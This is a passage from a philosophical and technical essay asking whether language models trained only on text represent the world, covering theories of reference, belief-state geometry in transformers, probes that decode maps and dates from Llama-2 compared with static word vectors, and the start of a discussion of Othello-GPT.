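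The comparison with a frog supports Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument less than it might seem to. A frog that swallows a lead pellet gets no nourishment, however much the pellet looks like a fly, but a model that gives a false answer still gets its reward if the grader believes it. Their argument is therefore strongest when graders check answers against something other than opinion, for example by running a program the model wrote or by measuring a distance. Looking Cairo up in an atlas is an intermediate case, since the atlas is another text but depends on careful measurements.

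Human feedback cannot have given the states that Gurnee and Tegmark found their function, because the Llama-2 models they studied had been trained only to predict text. Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that prediction alone may, in limited areas, select states for the information they carry about the world. For example, a state that tracks latitude helps a model predict sentences about climate because those sentences reflect the real climate. Someone who thinks the states are about text would reply that the sentences are enough to explain the selection, whatever led people to write them.

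Williams reaches a similar difficulty in a different way. On his account, a model's states can be about the world if they match it, the model exploits that match, and this explains its success at a task. But a text-only model's tasks seem to be about text. The same behaviour can count as saying where Cairo is or as producing the words that usually follow, and the match between the model's states and the city explains success only at the first task.

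### What activations or further training could settle

Two language models could have identical weights even if one learned from ordinary text and the other from identical text that a random generator produced by an astronomically unlikely coincidence. Their activations would be the same, so every probe and intervention would give the same result. Theories that make aboutness depend on history imply that only the first model's states or words can be about Cairo, while theories that make it depend only on internal relations imply that the two models do not differ in meaning.

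| Theory | Could facts about activations decide the matter? | Would images, feedback or action change the verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| Dignāga's two conditions, applied by a realist | They can establish the form but not the cause. | They could add a causal route that does not pass through text. |
| Bender and Koller | No. It depends on whether the model had access to more than linguistic form. | Yes. Each could supply a connection that they think form lacks. |
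| Reference through the history of use | No. It depends on where the words came from. | No. The words can refer already. |
| Internal relations | Yes for internal role, but not for reference. | They would add relations, and so enrich the meaning. |
| Yetman's conditions | Largely, if the evidence includes behaviour. But they leave open whether the content is text or world. | Not on their own, though they could add new features to represent. |
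| Function of tracking the world | Only in part. One also needs to know why training favoured the state. | Feedback and action could, if the world determines what counts as success. |

Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that images are either necessary or sufficient for a model's states to refer to the world. A photograph of Cairo depends on light from the city rather than on a writer's description, but it still stands between the model and the city. If training rewards a model for matching pictures with captions, a sceptic can say that its states are about patterns of pixels and words.

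Images could still help by complicating the sceptic's account of what a state is about. The philosopher Fred Dretske suggested that a system with several independent ways of detecting a thing has a better claim to represent the thing itself than a system with only one. Suppose the same state becomes active for the name "Cairo", an aerial photograph of the city and a recording of its street noise. These inputs have little in common except their connection to Cairo. The city explains why they belong together, though a sceptic could still say that the state is about a long list of words, pixels and sounds. The city explains much less if the model learned to connect the inputs only from captions, because they then share a caption as well.

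Action gives a clearer standard of error. If a model uses its internal state for latitude to steer an aircraft to Cairo, and that state is ten degrees out, the aircraft misses the city even if every book and every grader agrees with the model. On the functional theory, however, a single flight does not change the state's function. That happens only if the failure leads someone to correct the model or replace it with one that reaches Cairo. A model that learned from text and then flew the aircraft without further training would be using a state that still had the function its original training gave it.

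## What a predictor of text can recover about the world

Theories of aboutness start from internal states that already match something. How much of the world can a model's states come to match if it is trained only to predict text? The question is largely mathematical, and parts of it have exact answers.

### A definition of "world model"

Li and colleagues offer a definition that researchers can test. *W* is the world, and an observation function α turns it into the network's input *X*. For a language model, α covers everything that lies between the Nile and a sentence about it, including surveyors, authors and websites. The earlier layers of the network, *f*₁, turn the input into an internal state *Z*, and the later layers, *f*₂, turn that state into the output *Y*:

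*W* —α→ *X* —*f*₁→ *Z* —*f*₂→ *Y*.

Now let *M* be a simplified description of the world, such as a list of latitudes. The state *Z* contains *M* as a world model if a simple function *g* reads *M* off *Z*, a simple function φ reads *M* off the world itself, and the two always agree:

*g*(*f*₁(α(*w*))) = φ(*w*) for every state *w* of the world.

In the Cairo example, *g* is the probe and φ is the surveyor's measurement. The equation holds if the probe gets the same latitude from the model's state that the surveyor gets from the city. Real networks satisfy it only approximately, and Li and colleagues warn that such a network may be combining a world model with rules of thumb.

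Both functions must be simple. Otherwise, one could pick any *g*, define φ as whatever the whole chain produces, and find a "world model" in every network. Researchers usually require *g* to be linear and φ to be something a person can describe.

Some trivial cases still satisfy the equation, so Li and colleagues add conditions. A world model is *learned* only if no comparably simple function can compute *M* directly from the input. Suppose a network receives the angle of a swinging pendulum at regular intervals and learns to predict the next angle, and a probe then finds the pendulum's speed in the activations. The speed would not count as learned under this condition, because subtracting one input angle from the next already gives the approximate speed.

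A theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens shows how common this is. If describing a system's state takes *n* numbers, then under mild conditions 2*n* + 1 successive readings of a single quantity contain a smooth copy of the whole state. A pendulum's state consists of an angle and a speed, so five readings of the angle are enough. The same worry applies to geography. Word counts already contain a rough map, so Li and colleagues think more work is needed to show that the map Gurnee and Tegmark found is learned. Experiments with static word embeddings are directly relevant to this question.

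A world model is *emergent* only if no simple function can compute *M* from the output. A network trained to output latitudes must compute them somewhere, so finding them in a late layer doesn't show that it has an emergent world model.

A world model is *causal* if some aspect of the output depends on it. This excludes a map that a probe can find but the later layers never use. Li and colleagues call a world model *causally complete* if it determines the entire output. They think this may happen in small networks trained on arithmetic but probably not in a chatbot. The sentiment neuron in the review-writing network was causal but not complete, since it did not determine the next character. In general-purpose systems, Li and colleagues expect to find at most *local* world models, which work only for certain kinds of input.

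### The limit set by the data

The world reaches a language model only through its training data *D* and its current input *X*. As long as the developers have not built in facts by some other route, the internal state can therefore carry no more information about the world than the data and the input do:

*I*(*W*, *Z*) ≤ *I*(*W*, (*X*, *D*)).

Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality. Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, apply it to models trained on descriptions. If a description leaves η bits of uncertainty among *m* possible answers, any model that relies on the description must give a wrong answer with a probability of at least

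(η − 1) / log₂(*m* − 1).

Suppose that every surviving text places a lost village a day's walk from Cairo without giving the direction, so that sixteen compass directions are equally likely. Then η is 4 and *m* is 16, and the formula gives an error rate of at least 77 per cent. The true minimum is 15 in 16, since the model can only guess; the formula is a general bound and is often loose. The bound does not depend on the model's size or training, so a bigger model would not help.

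Vandeventer and colleagues, whose company is developing an alternative to language models, conclude that language is the wrong basis for quantitative reasoning. The inequality doesn't support so broad a conclusion. By their own definition, a description can be faithful for one question and useless for another. The latitude of Cairo, unlike the direction of the lost village, appears in many texts.

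The inequality means that the network's layers cannot add information about the world, but their computation can still make existing information easier to use. For example, a table of straight-line distances between a hundred towns fixes the shape of the map, apart from which way is north and whether the map is mirror-reversed, yet nobody can see that shape by looking at the table. Someone who works out the map has no more information in Shannon's sense, but can see at a glance which towns lie on the way to which.

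Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, trace the puzzle to the assumption in Shannon's theory that the observer has unlimited computing power. They define epiplexity, which measures how much structure an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. One of their examples is AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at board games by playing against itself, starting only from the rules. The rules already determined which moves were good, but finding those moves took an enormous amount of computation. A learned world model is similar in that the information was already in the text, and training put it into a form that a simple probe can read.

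### Weather reports and market reports

Even an ideal predictor usually cannot tell exactly what state the world is in. It can only assign a probability to each possible hidden state of the process behind the text, and the list of these probabilities is called its belief state. "Belief" is a technical term here and does not imply conviction or experience.

Suppose a newspaper prints one symbol each day, ▲ for sun or ▼ for rain. The weather stays the same from one day to the next with probability 0.9, and the newspaper reports it correctly with probability 0.8. A predictor sees only the symbols. It starts by treating sun and rain as equally likely, and then the newspaper prints ▲.

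- Sun today: (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.
- Sun tomorrow: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.
- ▲ in tomorrow's paper: 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.644.

The probability of sun rises to about 0.92 if tomorrow's symbol is ▲ and falls to about 0.42 if it is ▼. The predictor never needs to reread old newspapers, because the current probability of sun contains all the information in them that helps predict later ones.

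The same method works for any number of hidden states. Let η be the current list of probabilities, and let the table *T*⁽ˣ⁾ give the chance of each move between hidden states together with the printing of symbol *x*. After the predictor sees *x*, the new list is

η′ = η*T*⁽ˣ⁾ / (the sum of the entries of η*T*⁽ˣ⁾).

In another town, a newspaper prints ▲ when the stock market is rising and ▼ when it is falling. The market keeps its direction with probability 0.9, and the paper is right with probability 0.8. The calculations are the same as before, so the two papers produce text with the same statistics. After one ▲, the best internal state for predicting either paper is 0.8, which is the probability of sun in one town and of a rising market in the other. A network trained on one paper would predict the other equally well, and no probe or intervention could reveal which paper it had learned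 from.

Unlike the random generator's match, this one does not depend on luck, and it would last for a million years. Within the first town, the symbols do not even show that ▲ means sun, because a newspaper that got the weather wrong four days out of five would print text with the same statistics.

The definition of a world model does not resolve this, because the researcher has to say what *W* is. With the same *g*, the network contains a model of the weather if *W* is the weather and a model of the market if *W* is the market. Dignāga's cause condition distinguishes the two, since the weather produced one text and the market produced the other, but applying it requires knowing where the text came from.

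The text does rule out some sources. An editor who tossed a coin every day would repeat the previous day's symbol half the time, but these papers repeat it 64.4 per cent of the time. Something behind the text must therefore have a state that tends to last. That could be the weather or the market, but an editor whose good and bad moods lasted equally long could produce the same text. Vasubandhu likewise traced orderly experience to mental causes.

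### Belief states inside networks

An ideal predictor tracks belief states, but a trained network might find some other way to predict well. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether small transformers, the kind of network that language models use, track belief states. One of them learned to predict sequences made up of three different symbols, generated by a process with three hidden states.

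A belief about three states can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. When the researchers plotted the ideal belief for every possible sequence, the points formed a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. They then fitted a linear probe to map the network's activations, each a list of 64 numbers, to points in the triangle, and the same fractal appeared. It also appeared when they fitted the probe to a fifth of the cases and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief went with which sequence, the pattern collapsed to a point, so the probe alone did not produce the fractal.

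This result has a limitation that the newspaper example makes clear. If *b* is the current probability of sun, the probability that the next symbol will be ▲ is

0.26 + 0.48*b*.

Anyone who knows the network's prediction can therefore work out *b*. By Li and colleagues' standard, this belief is not emergent, because the output already contains it. In the three-symbol process, too, the next-symbol predictions largely preserved the arrangement of the beliefs.

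A second experiment avoids the problem by using a process that prints two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they are the same, and then starts again. Once the position in the cycle can be inferred, the second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the first bit was. But a predictor has to retain the first bit to predict the third. The distances between the network's internal states closely matched the distances between belief states (*R*² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) but poorly matched the distances between next-symbol predictions (0.31). The network had learned distinctions that affect later predictions but not the next one.

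These processes had three to five hidden states, and Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network uses the belief states to carry out its updates. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied how the network computes these states. Exact updating takes the symbols in order, but a transformer's attention mechanism, which brings in information from earlier positions, handles them in parallel. Each earlier symbol adds a correction to a starting belief, and older symbols count for less. This produces a different fractal from the one exact updating gives, and Piotrowski and colleagues could predict its shape. The rest of the layer then turns it into the fractal that exact updating gives.

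The pattern in a network's activations may not reveal what produced the text. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained transformers and older kinds of network on a process that a single quantum bit can generate exactly but no ordinary machine with a finite number of hidden states can. The networks all developed states that matched beliefs about the quantum bit, although the training data were entirely classical. Someone who took the activations as a picture of the source would wrongly conclude that a quantum device had written the text. Riechers and colleagues explain that many different mechanisms can produce the same process, and that the arrangement of beliefs depends only on the process.

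In *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues combined the outputs of five hidden processes into single tokens, so that nothing in a token showed that it had five parts. Tracking all the combinations together would take 242 dimensions, but the network tracked the processes separately and used about ten. This is good evidence that prediction can uncover hidden parts of a source. However, when the researchers linked the processes so that separate tracking lost some accuracy, networks still began by tracking them separately. An internal state that divides neatly into parts may therefore reflect the network's tendency to track things separately as well as the structure of the world.

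All these networks learned from artificial sequences. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched for similar patterns in Gemma-2-9B, a language model trained on natural text. Five of 13 candidates passed a test of whether position within the pattern predicts the next token better than any single feature does. Interventions also supported the interpretation for only one candidate, which had passed the prediction test only near the corners of its triangle. It seemed to track whether a passage is in the first, second or third person. The other candidates concerned things like formality and grammatical role, so even if they are belief states, they are about the writing rather than about places or weather.

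### The same structure described in two ways

A belief state is defined in terms of a hidden world, but one can describe the same thing without mentioning a world at all. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, sort the possible pasts of a process by what they predict. Two pasts *s* and *s*′ belong to the same group if

P(future | *s*) = P(future | *s*′) for every possible future.

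They call these groups causal states. For processes whose statistics do not change over time, they prove that knowing the group is as useful for prediction as knowing the whole past. Any other grouping that predicts equally well subdivides these groups, so the causal states are the smallest set that predicts this well, and the only one of that size.

In the newspaper example, grouping pasts by the probability of sun gives the same groups as grouping them by what they predict. Pasts that give the same probability of sun lead to the same predictions for every later newspaper, and the formula 0.26 + 0.48*b* shows that pasts that give different probabilities lead to different predictions for tomorrow's symbol. For example, the pasts that give a 0.8 chance that it is sunny are the same ones after which ▲ has a 0.644 chance of coming next. A probe that finds one grouping has also found the other,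 so it cannot show that the network models the weather instead of summarising text.

The two descriptions match only if the description of the world leaves out anything that doesn't affect the text. Suppose some sunny days are windy, but the wind affects neither the newspaper nor the later weather. A full description of the town would include the wind, but no grouping of past newspapers could recover it.

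Beliefs about the weather also differ from the weather itself, which has only two states, while the probability of sun can take infinitely many values. As *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) notes, the current causal state and the next symbol together determine the next causal state. Tomorrow's weather, however, is not determined by today's weather and tomorrow's symbol. If the newspaper never made a mistake, only its latest symbol would matter for prediction. Pasts would then fall into two groups, those ending in ▲ and those ending in ▼, which would correspond exactly to sun and rain. The hidden states of the world and the groupings of text would be the same mathematical object. Something similar holds for games such as Othello, where the moves so far determine the board.

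*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) proves a result of this kind for a more complicated class of hidden processes. Grouping configurations by the observations they lead to recovers the true hidden states but not their names, so we can't tell whether a state concerns the weather or the market. The proof also assumes that different hidden states always make an observable difference, which is not true of the wind.

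The term "causal state" can mislead because Shalizi and Crutchfield use "cause" in a deliberately weak sense, to mean that one kind of event regularly follows another. *Causal blankets* (2020) adds that one must observe the whole system to guarantee that causal states show what would happen if things were different. For example, barometer readings help predict storms, but pushing the needle down does not cause one. Text is always a partial record of the world, so a state that predicts text well may wrongly predict what an action would do.

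A Yogācārin could accept the description in terms of groupings. A seed is whatever past experience leaves behind that affects later experience, which is close to the definition of a causal state with "experience" in place of "text". A realist can also accept this description, since it leaves open what produced the order in experience.

### How richer text narrows the possibilities

A single newspaper symbol carries very little information. Real text carries much more, but *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) points out that several hidden states can still produce the same text, so a predictor may be unable to recover them exactly. Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Need World Models for AGI* that more data alone may not remove the ambiguity. They are right about more data of the same kind, as the two newspapers show, but a different kind of data can help a great deal.

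Adding a new kind of text can rule out some of the possible worlds that would have produced the statistics we observe, but it can't add any, because a world must still fit the original text. If the newspaper begins to print the date, and ▲ turns out to be more common in summer, a market unaffected by the seasons no longer fits. If the paper also prints the level of the river, which rises after a run of ▼, the market would have to be connected to something that behaves like a river.

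The text about Cairo includes distances, flight times, crops, temperatures and the hour of sunset on thousands of dates. A world with Cairo in Norway would have to differ in all these respects and still produce the same sentences. The worlds that could plausibly have produced the text share most of our world's structure, at least in the respects that people write about. A model trained only on text can therefore end up with an accurate map.

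No amount of text can rule out two kinds of rival to the actual world. One is a world with the same structure but made of different things, as the market was to the weather. The other is the pattern of word use, though richer text makes this rival less believable as a complete account of where the text came from. People in Lagos and Lima who have never read one another's work write down times and distances that agree on where Cairo is. Their writing would be unlikely to agree so well if the city did not exist.

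## Decoding places and dates from a model's activations

Text about Cairo contains enough information to work out where the city is, but a model trained on that text may not have extracted it. To find out, researchers look for internal states tied to a place or a time. Place and time were also the realist's first two demands, which Vasubandhu answered with the example of a dreamed village. In the debate about language models, people cite decoded places and dates as evidence of an internal model of the world. The obvious test of that argument is whether the same places and dates can be decoded from something much simpler.

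### Maps and timelines in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark compiled three lists of places and three lists of people, works and headlines with dates. They trained linear probes on part of each list and tested them on the rest. Their measure of accuracy, *R*², compares the probe with someone who always guesses the average:

*R*² = 1 − (sum of the probe's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors when guessing the average).

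A perfect probe scores 1, one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0, and one that does worse gets a negative score. At 0.75, the squared errors are a quarter of what guessing the average would give, so a typical error is about half as large.

| List | Smallest model (7 billion parameters) | Largest model (70 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 0.80 | 0.86 |
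| Places in New York City | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures, by year of death | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books, by release date | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| News headlines, by publication date | 0.56 | 0.75 |

The probes' accuracy rose through the first half of the network's layers and then levelled off. Asking for the latitude and longitude before giving the name made little difference, so the model seems to compute the location whether or not it is asked to. Nonlinear probes did hardly any better than linear ones.

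Gurnee and Tegmark took these results as evidence that the models had learned more than superficial statistics. They worried that the model might represent only which country a place is in, so they trained probes with one country left out and tested them on places in that country. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. Random guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, the share was 0.07 in the ordinary test and 0.16 when the country was left out. The probe tended to put a left-out country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. They called this weak evidence, because the model might be sorting places into groups that cross borders. If a model grouped Egypt with both "North Africa" and "the eastern Mediterranean", the probe would put Egypt in roughly the right place even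 if the model didn't represent latitude.

"Language Models Represent Space and Time" also reports an experiment on a neuron whose output tracked release dates in the smallest Llama-2 model. The prompt said that a famous song, film or book "was written in 19", and the model had to supply the next digit. Holding the neuron at different values changed the predicted decade in all three cases, so the neuron can affect what the model writes about dates.

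### How much is already in the word associations

Barenholtz repeated the analysis for the world's places and the historical figures, but gave the probe static word vectors instead of activations, averaging the vectors for names of several words. Across three sets of vectors, *R*² ranged from 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and from 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. When Barenholtz repeated the original experiment with activations from the smallest Llama-2 model, the probe reached 0.87 for coordinates and 0.78 for year of death.

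So a table of word associations yields more than half as much by this measure. We can identify some of the words responsible, and none of them refers to longitude. The vectors for places further east are closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", and those for places further west are closer to words connected with American universities.

The model still does considerably better, but much of its advantage comes from putting places in the right country. Barenholtz predicted each place's position using only its country, by taking the average position of the places there. This gave an *R*² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than anything decoded from a model. A high *R*² is therefore possible without any information about where places lie within a country.

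One can measure how well a probe orders places within countries by subtracting each country's average from the predicted and true coordinates, then correlating what is left. A perfect ordering gives 1, and a model that represented only countries would give 0. Llama-2 scored 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, while GloVe's static word vectors scored 0.06 and 0.05. When Barenholtz replaced each Llama-2 prediction with the average prediction for that country, *R*² for latitude rose from 0.88 to 0.93, because the probe's placement of towns within countries contained more error than useful detail.

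The historical figures show the same thing more clearly. The list covers nearly 2,800 years, so a predictor given only the correct century scores 1.00 after rounding. No representation meaningfully ordered the figures within a century.

An average of word vectors is also the same for Cairo in Egypt and Cairo in Illinois. Barenholtz therefore tried static vectors that each represent a single Wikipedia article and reflect the words around links to it and the articles it is linked with. These entity vectors exist for 89 per cent of the places and 63 per cent of the figures. The table compares representations on those items alone, giving the median error and *R*² for latitude, then longitude. Pythia is another family of language models trained on text.

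| Representation | Places: *R*² | Places: median error | Figures: *R*² | Figures: median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

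Whether static entity vectors match a language model depends on the measure. Their *R*² is almost the same as Pythia's on places and very close to Llama-2's on dates, but their median error on places is twice Pythia's. *R*² squares the errors, so a few very large ones can greatly lower the score of a model that is accurate on most places. Pythia may make such errors by confusing places with similar names, which the entity vectors cannot do.

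Barenholtz found a similar pattern for inner states. Other researchers had decoded from 25 language models whether a sentence describes pain. Given one pain sentence and one comparison sentence, averaged static word vectors scored the pain sentence higher 85 to 88 per cent of the time, compared with 91 to 100 per cent for the models. Static vectors could also identify emotions in stories that never name them, since stories about grief, for example, share much of their vocabulary.

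### The test with missing continents

In a harder test, Barenholtz left out a whole continent at a time. Every representation did worse than guessing the average position of the missing places. Llama-2's *R*² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude.

A linear probe would fail part of this test even if the model contained a perfect globe, so the result is weaker evidence against an internal map than it looks. Suppose the model stored each city as a point on a sphere, using three coordinates. Longitude is not a weighted sum of those coordinates. A weighted sum can approximate it fairly well in the eastern hemisphere, but the same formula would then put New Orleans, at 90 degrees west, at roughly 90 degrees east, near Dhaka. With the Americas missing, Llama-2's median error in longitude was 152 degrees, the kind of error we would expect from such a probe. *A Survey on the Linear Representation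 Hypothesis* (2026) notes that a linear probe can fail because the structure is present in a form it cannot read.

Except near the poles, latitude is close to a weighted sum of a point's three coordinates on a globe, so the probe's failure on latitude can't be explained by the model representing places as points on a globe. Either the model has no single map of the world, or its map is too distorted for a probe trained on four continents to work on the fifth.

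Decoding worked a little better for dates. When Barenholtz left out one period of history at a time, Llama-2 scored 0.19, while every kind of static vector scored below zero. This is a small success, but word associations alone did not achieve it.

### What the model adds

Barenholtz leaves open whether language models have world models, and the comparison leaves several points in the models' favour.

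One is that someone had already matched each name to the right Wikipedia article for the entity vectors, whereas Llama-2 had to work out from the words alone which place or person was meant. The vectors also came from Wikipedia, the source of the place names. They show that fixed associations can hold most of the information once the referent is identified, but a language model also has to identify the referent.

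The most telling evidence for the model comes from a test in which Barenholtz subtracted from Llama-2's activations everything that could be predicted from a place's country. A new probe could no longer locate places on the world map, but it ordered them within their countries better than before, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The original probe presumably missed much of this order because differences between countries dominated what it was fitted to predict. When Barenholtz also subtracted whatever the static vectors could predict, correlations of 0.46 and 0.39 remained. The model therefore represents more about a place's location than its country and what those static vectors capture.

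A sceptic can attribute the remainder to richer associations, since each province has its own politicians and newspapers. That may be true, but the smaller the areas these associations distinguish, the less this explanation differs from saying that the model has a map. Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that the model represents a position as a mixture of nearby reference points, at several levels of detail. If the associations divide a country into small enough districts and the model arranges them correctly, it is hard to say how the arrangement falls short of a map.

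It is unclear how detailed these representations are. Gurnee and Tegmark's results for New York were poor, though they improved with model size. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked three recent open models, with 9 to 20 billion parameters, to describe locations in Los Angeles and London. Before further training, two of them scored worse than descriptions picked at random. The scoring compared their answers with the wording of Airbnb listings, so an accurate description in a different style could have lost points. After training on the listings, models that received coordinates as ordinary digits were best at recalling places they had seen, while models that received a code in which nearby places have similar values did better in districts missing from the training data. So a model can be very good at recalling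 what text says about particular places but less good at extending it to the places between them.

An experiment with invented places shows most clearly that a network can build a map that could not come from simple word counts. In *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025) scattered 1,024 places over a square of 100 by 100 kilometres and trained a small language model on sentences that gave the distance and direction between pairs of places, but never any coordinates. A probe then located places it had not been trained on with an average error of 1.2 kilometres, compared with 39 kilometres on the same model before this training. The probe was non-linear, but its failure on the untrained model shows that it could not produce the map by itself. There is also no obvious reason why nearby places would be mentioned together more often in this text,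 so the model had to use what the sentences stated. Ordinary text is far less systematic, so the experiment is better evidence of what a network can learn from text than of what Llama-2 learned from its own.

Location can also mean where one object is relative to another. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, gave a Llama-3.2 model sentences such as "The cup is above the table". Linear probes recovered the relation almost perfectly. In a three-dimensional subspace of the activations, the directions for "above" and "below" were nearly opposite, and the sum of "above" and "left" was close to the direction for "diagonally above and to the left". This pattern was much less clear in the full activations. They also added a relation's direction to the activations to test whether the output would shift towards that relation, and they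 report evidence that the model uses these directions in its predictions. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports more mixed results. On several spatial tasks, positions were only partly decodable, with *R*² no higher than 0.40, and the features that mattered were mostly different from task to task.

### Why word counts contain maps

It may seem strange that counting which words occur together should produce a map at all. The explanation begins with what a static vector is for. Programs that compute such vectors give each word a list of numbers so that the products of two words' lists reproduce how strongly the words are associated. The strength of association is roughly

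log [ P(*i*, *j*) / (P(*i*) P(*j*)) ],

where P(*i*, *j*) is the probability that words *i* and *j* occur close together and P(*i*) and P(*j*) are their separate probabilities. It is zero if the words occur together exactly as often as chance would predict.

Take the four seasons, and suppose that a season's association is 2 with itself, 1 with the seasons next to it and 0 with the opposite one. The following vectors reproduce these values:

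- spring: (1, 1, 0)
- summer: (1, 0, 1)
- autumn: (1, −1, 0)
- winter: (1, 0, −1)

For spring and summer, multiplying the matching entries and adding the products gives 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 1. The first entry is the same for every season. The other two place the seasons at equal intervals around a circle, in calendar order, although the only input was a table of associations.

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result. They assume that the association between two words depends only on how far apart the words are on some scale, such as the calendar or a map. The entries of the vectors then vary as waves along the scale. If association weakens steadily with distance, the slowest waves are the strongest, and a short vector keeps these. Months form a circle, and years form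 an open curve. For the states of the USA, the strongest patterns change gradually from one side of the country to the other. A linear probe can estimate a position by adding up a few such waves, more accurately as it uses more. Karkada and colleagues found that the predicted shapes closely matched those in static vectors and resembled those inside language models.

The circle of months does not even depend on sentences that mention two months. When Karkada and colleagues removed all the associations between months from the Wikipedia counts, the vectors still formed a circle in the right order. Their explanation is that many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. They model this by letting the time of year, *t*, affect the probability of each word:

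P(*i* | *t*) = P(*i*) (1 + *g*(*t* − *t*ᵢ)),

where *t*ᵢ is the time of year at which word *i* is most common and *g* falls off on either side of it. Two words that peak at the same time will then tend to occur together, and thousands of such words fix the position of "December" even if no sentence relates it to another month.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found the same circle in a simple network that compressed lists of which words appear in a passage. The arrangement saves space because "December" helps the network reconstruct "Christmas". *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) covers continuous quantities, such as dates, in language models. It shows that if the similarity of two nearby states depends only on how close their dates are, then the distance between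 states along their curve is proportional to the time between their dates. In the small model GPT-2, the states for the years of the twentieth century lay along a curve in almost perfect order.

These theories do not cover everything a language model does. Karkada and colleagues proved their results for static vectors, which cannot use context. They had to leave "May" out of the test with the removed associations, presumably because it is also a common verb. But in a language model, the arrangement of the months became more circular from layer to layer when the prompt made clear that "May" was a month. Models also sometimes learn a global arrangement when a list of pairs would be enough. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, trained models to memorise which points in an abstract network of paths are neighbours.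 The vectors the models learned also reflected the distances between points that had never appeared together. A shortage of memory does not explain this, since a lookup table would have been just as compact, and neither does the training task. The researchers trace the effect in a much simpler model to a bias that arises in training, but the cause in language models is still unknown.

### What follows from a decoded map

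Researchers need controls even to conclude that a model's activations contain information about location. One control, described in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), is to give words random labels and see how well a probe can do by memorising them. Another is to probe an untrained network, whose parameters are random. In *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), a probe predicted the coordinates of street intersections in Manhattan with an *R*² of 0.99 from a trained network, but it still reached about 0.5 from an untrained one. As *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) points out, a probe can succeed because of the network's design or because the information was already in the input.

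Static vectors are a control of the same kind. They are a counterexample to the inference from a decodable map to a world model that goes beyond word associations, but like Vasubandhu's dreamed village, they do not show that the conclusion is false. The argument about models has since moved, as the realist's did, to whether something more than associations better explains the extra order.

A representation derived from word statistics can still be a map. If towns call each other less often the further apart they are, someone could draw a passable map of the country from a telephone company's records. The static vectors show that much of Llama-2's map was already available in the text, without any complicated processing by the network. By the condition that Li and colleagues set for a "learned" world model, this origin counts against calling the coarse map learned, but it does not make the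 map less accurate.

Decoding tells us least about whether the states are about the places. In *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language*, Louwerse and Benesh (2012) counted how often city names occur together in *The Hobbit* and *The Lord of the Rings*. The counts predicted the cities' longitude and latitude in Tolkien's invented Middle-earth. People who had only read the books also placed the cities much as people who had memorised a map did. The method that works for Egypt can therefore also recover a map of places that do not exist from text about them. Being able to decode a latitude from a model's state for Cairo cannot be what makes that state about a real city.

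## Game boards, street maps and orbits: states a model computes and uses

The realist told Vasubandhu that dreamed food, unlike real food, does not relieve hunger. A map decoded from a model must likewise be shown to have effects, since a model may contain a map and never use it. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly by intervening on a network that learned a board game from lists of moves.

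### Othello-GPT

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. Suppose a row contains, in order, an empty square, two white discs and a black disc. Black may play on the empty square because this traps the two white discs. If the last disc were white, Black could play on the empty square only if the move trapped a disc in another direction.

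In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on records of such games. Each record listed the squares, such as D6 or E3, in the order the players filled them, and contained no board, colours or rules. One version learned from 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves, and another from just over 110,000 championship games. On new games, the random-game version's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 5.17 per cent for the championship version and 93 per cent for an untrained network.

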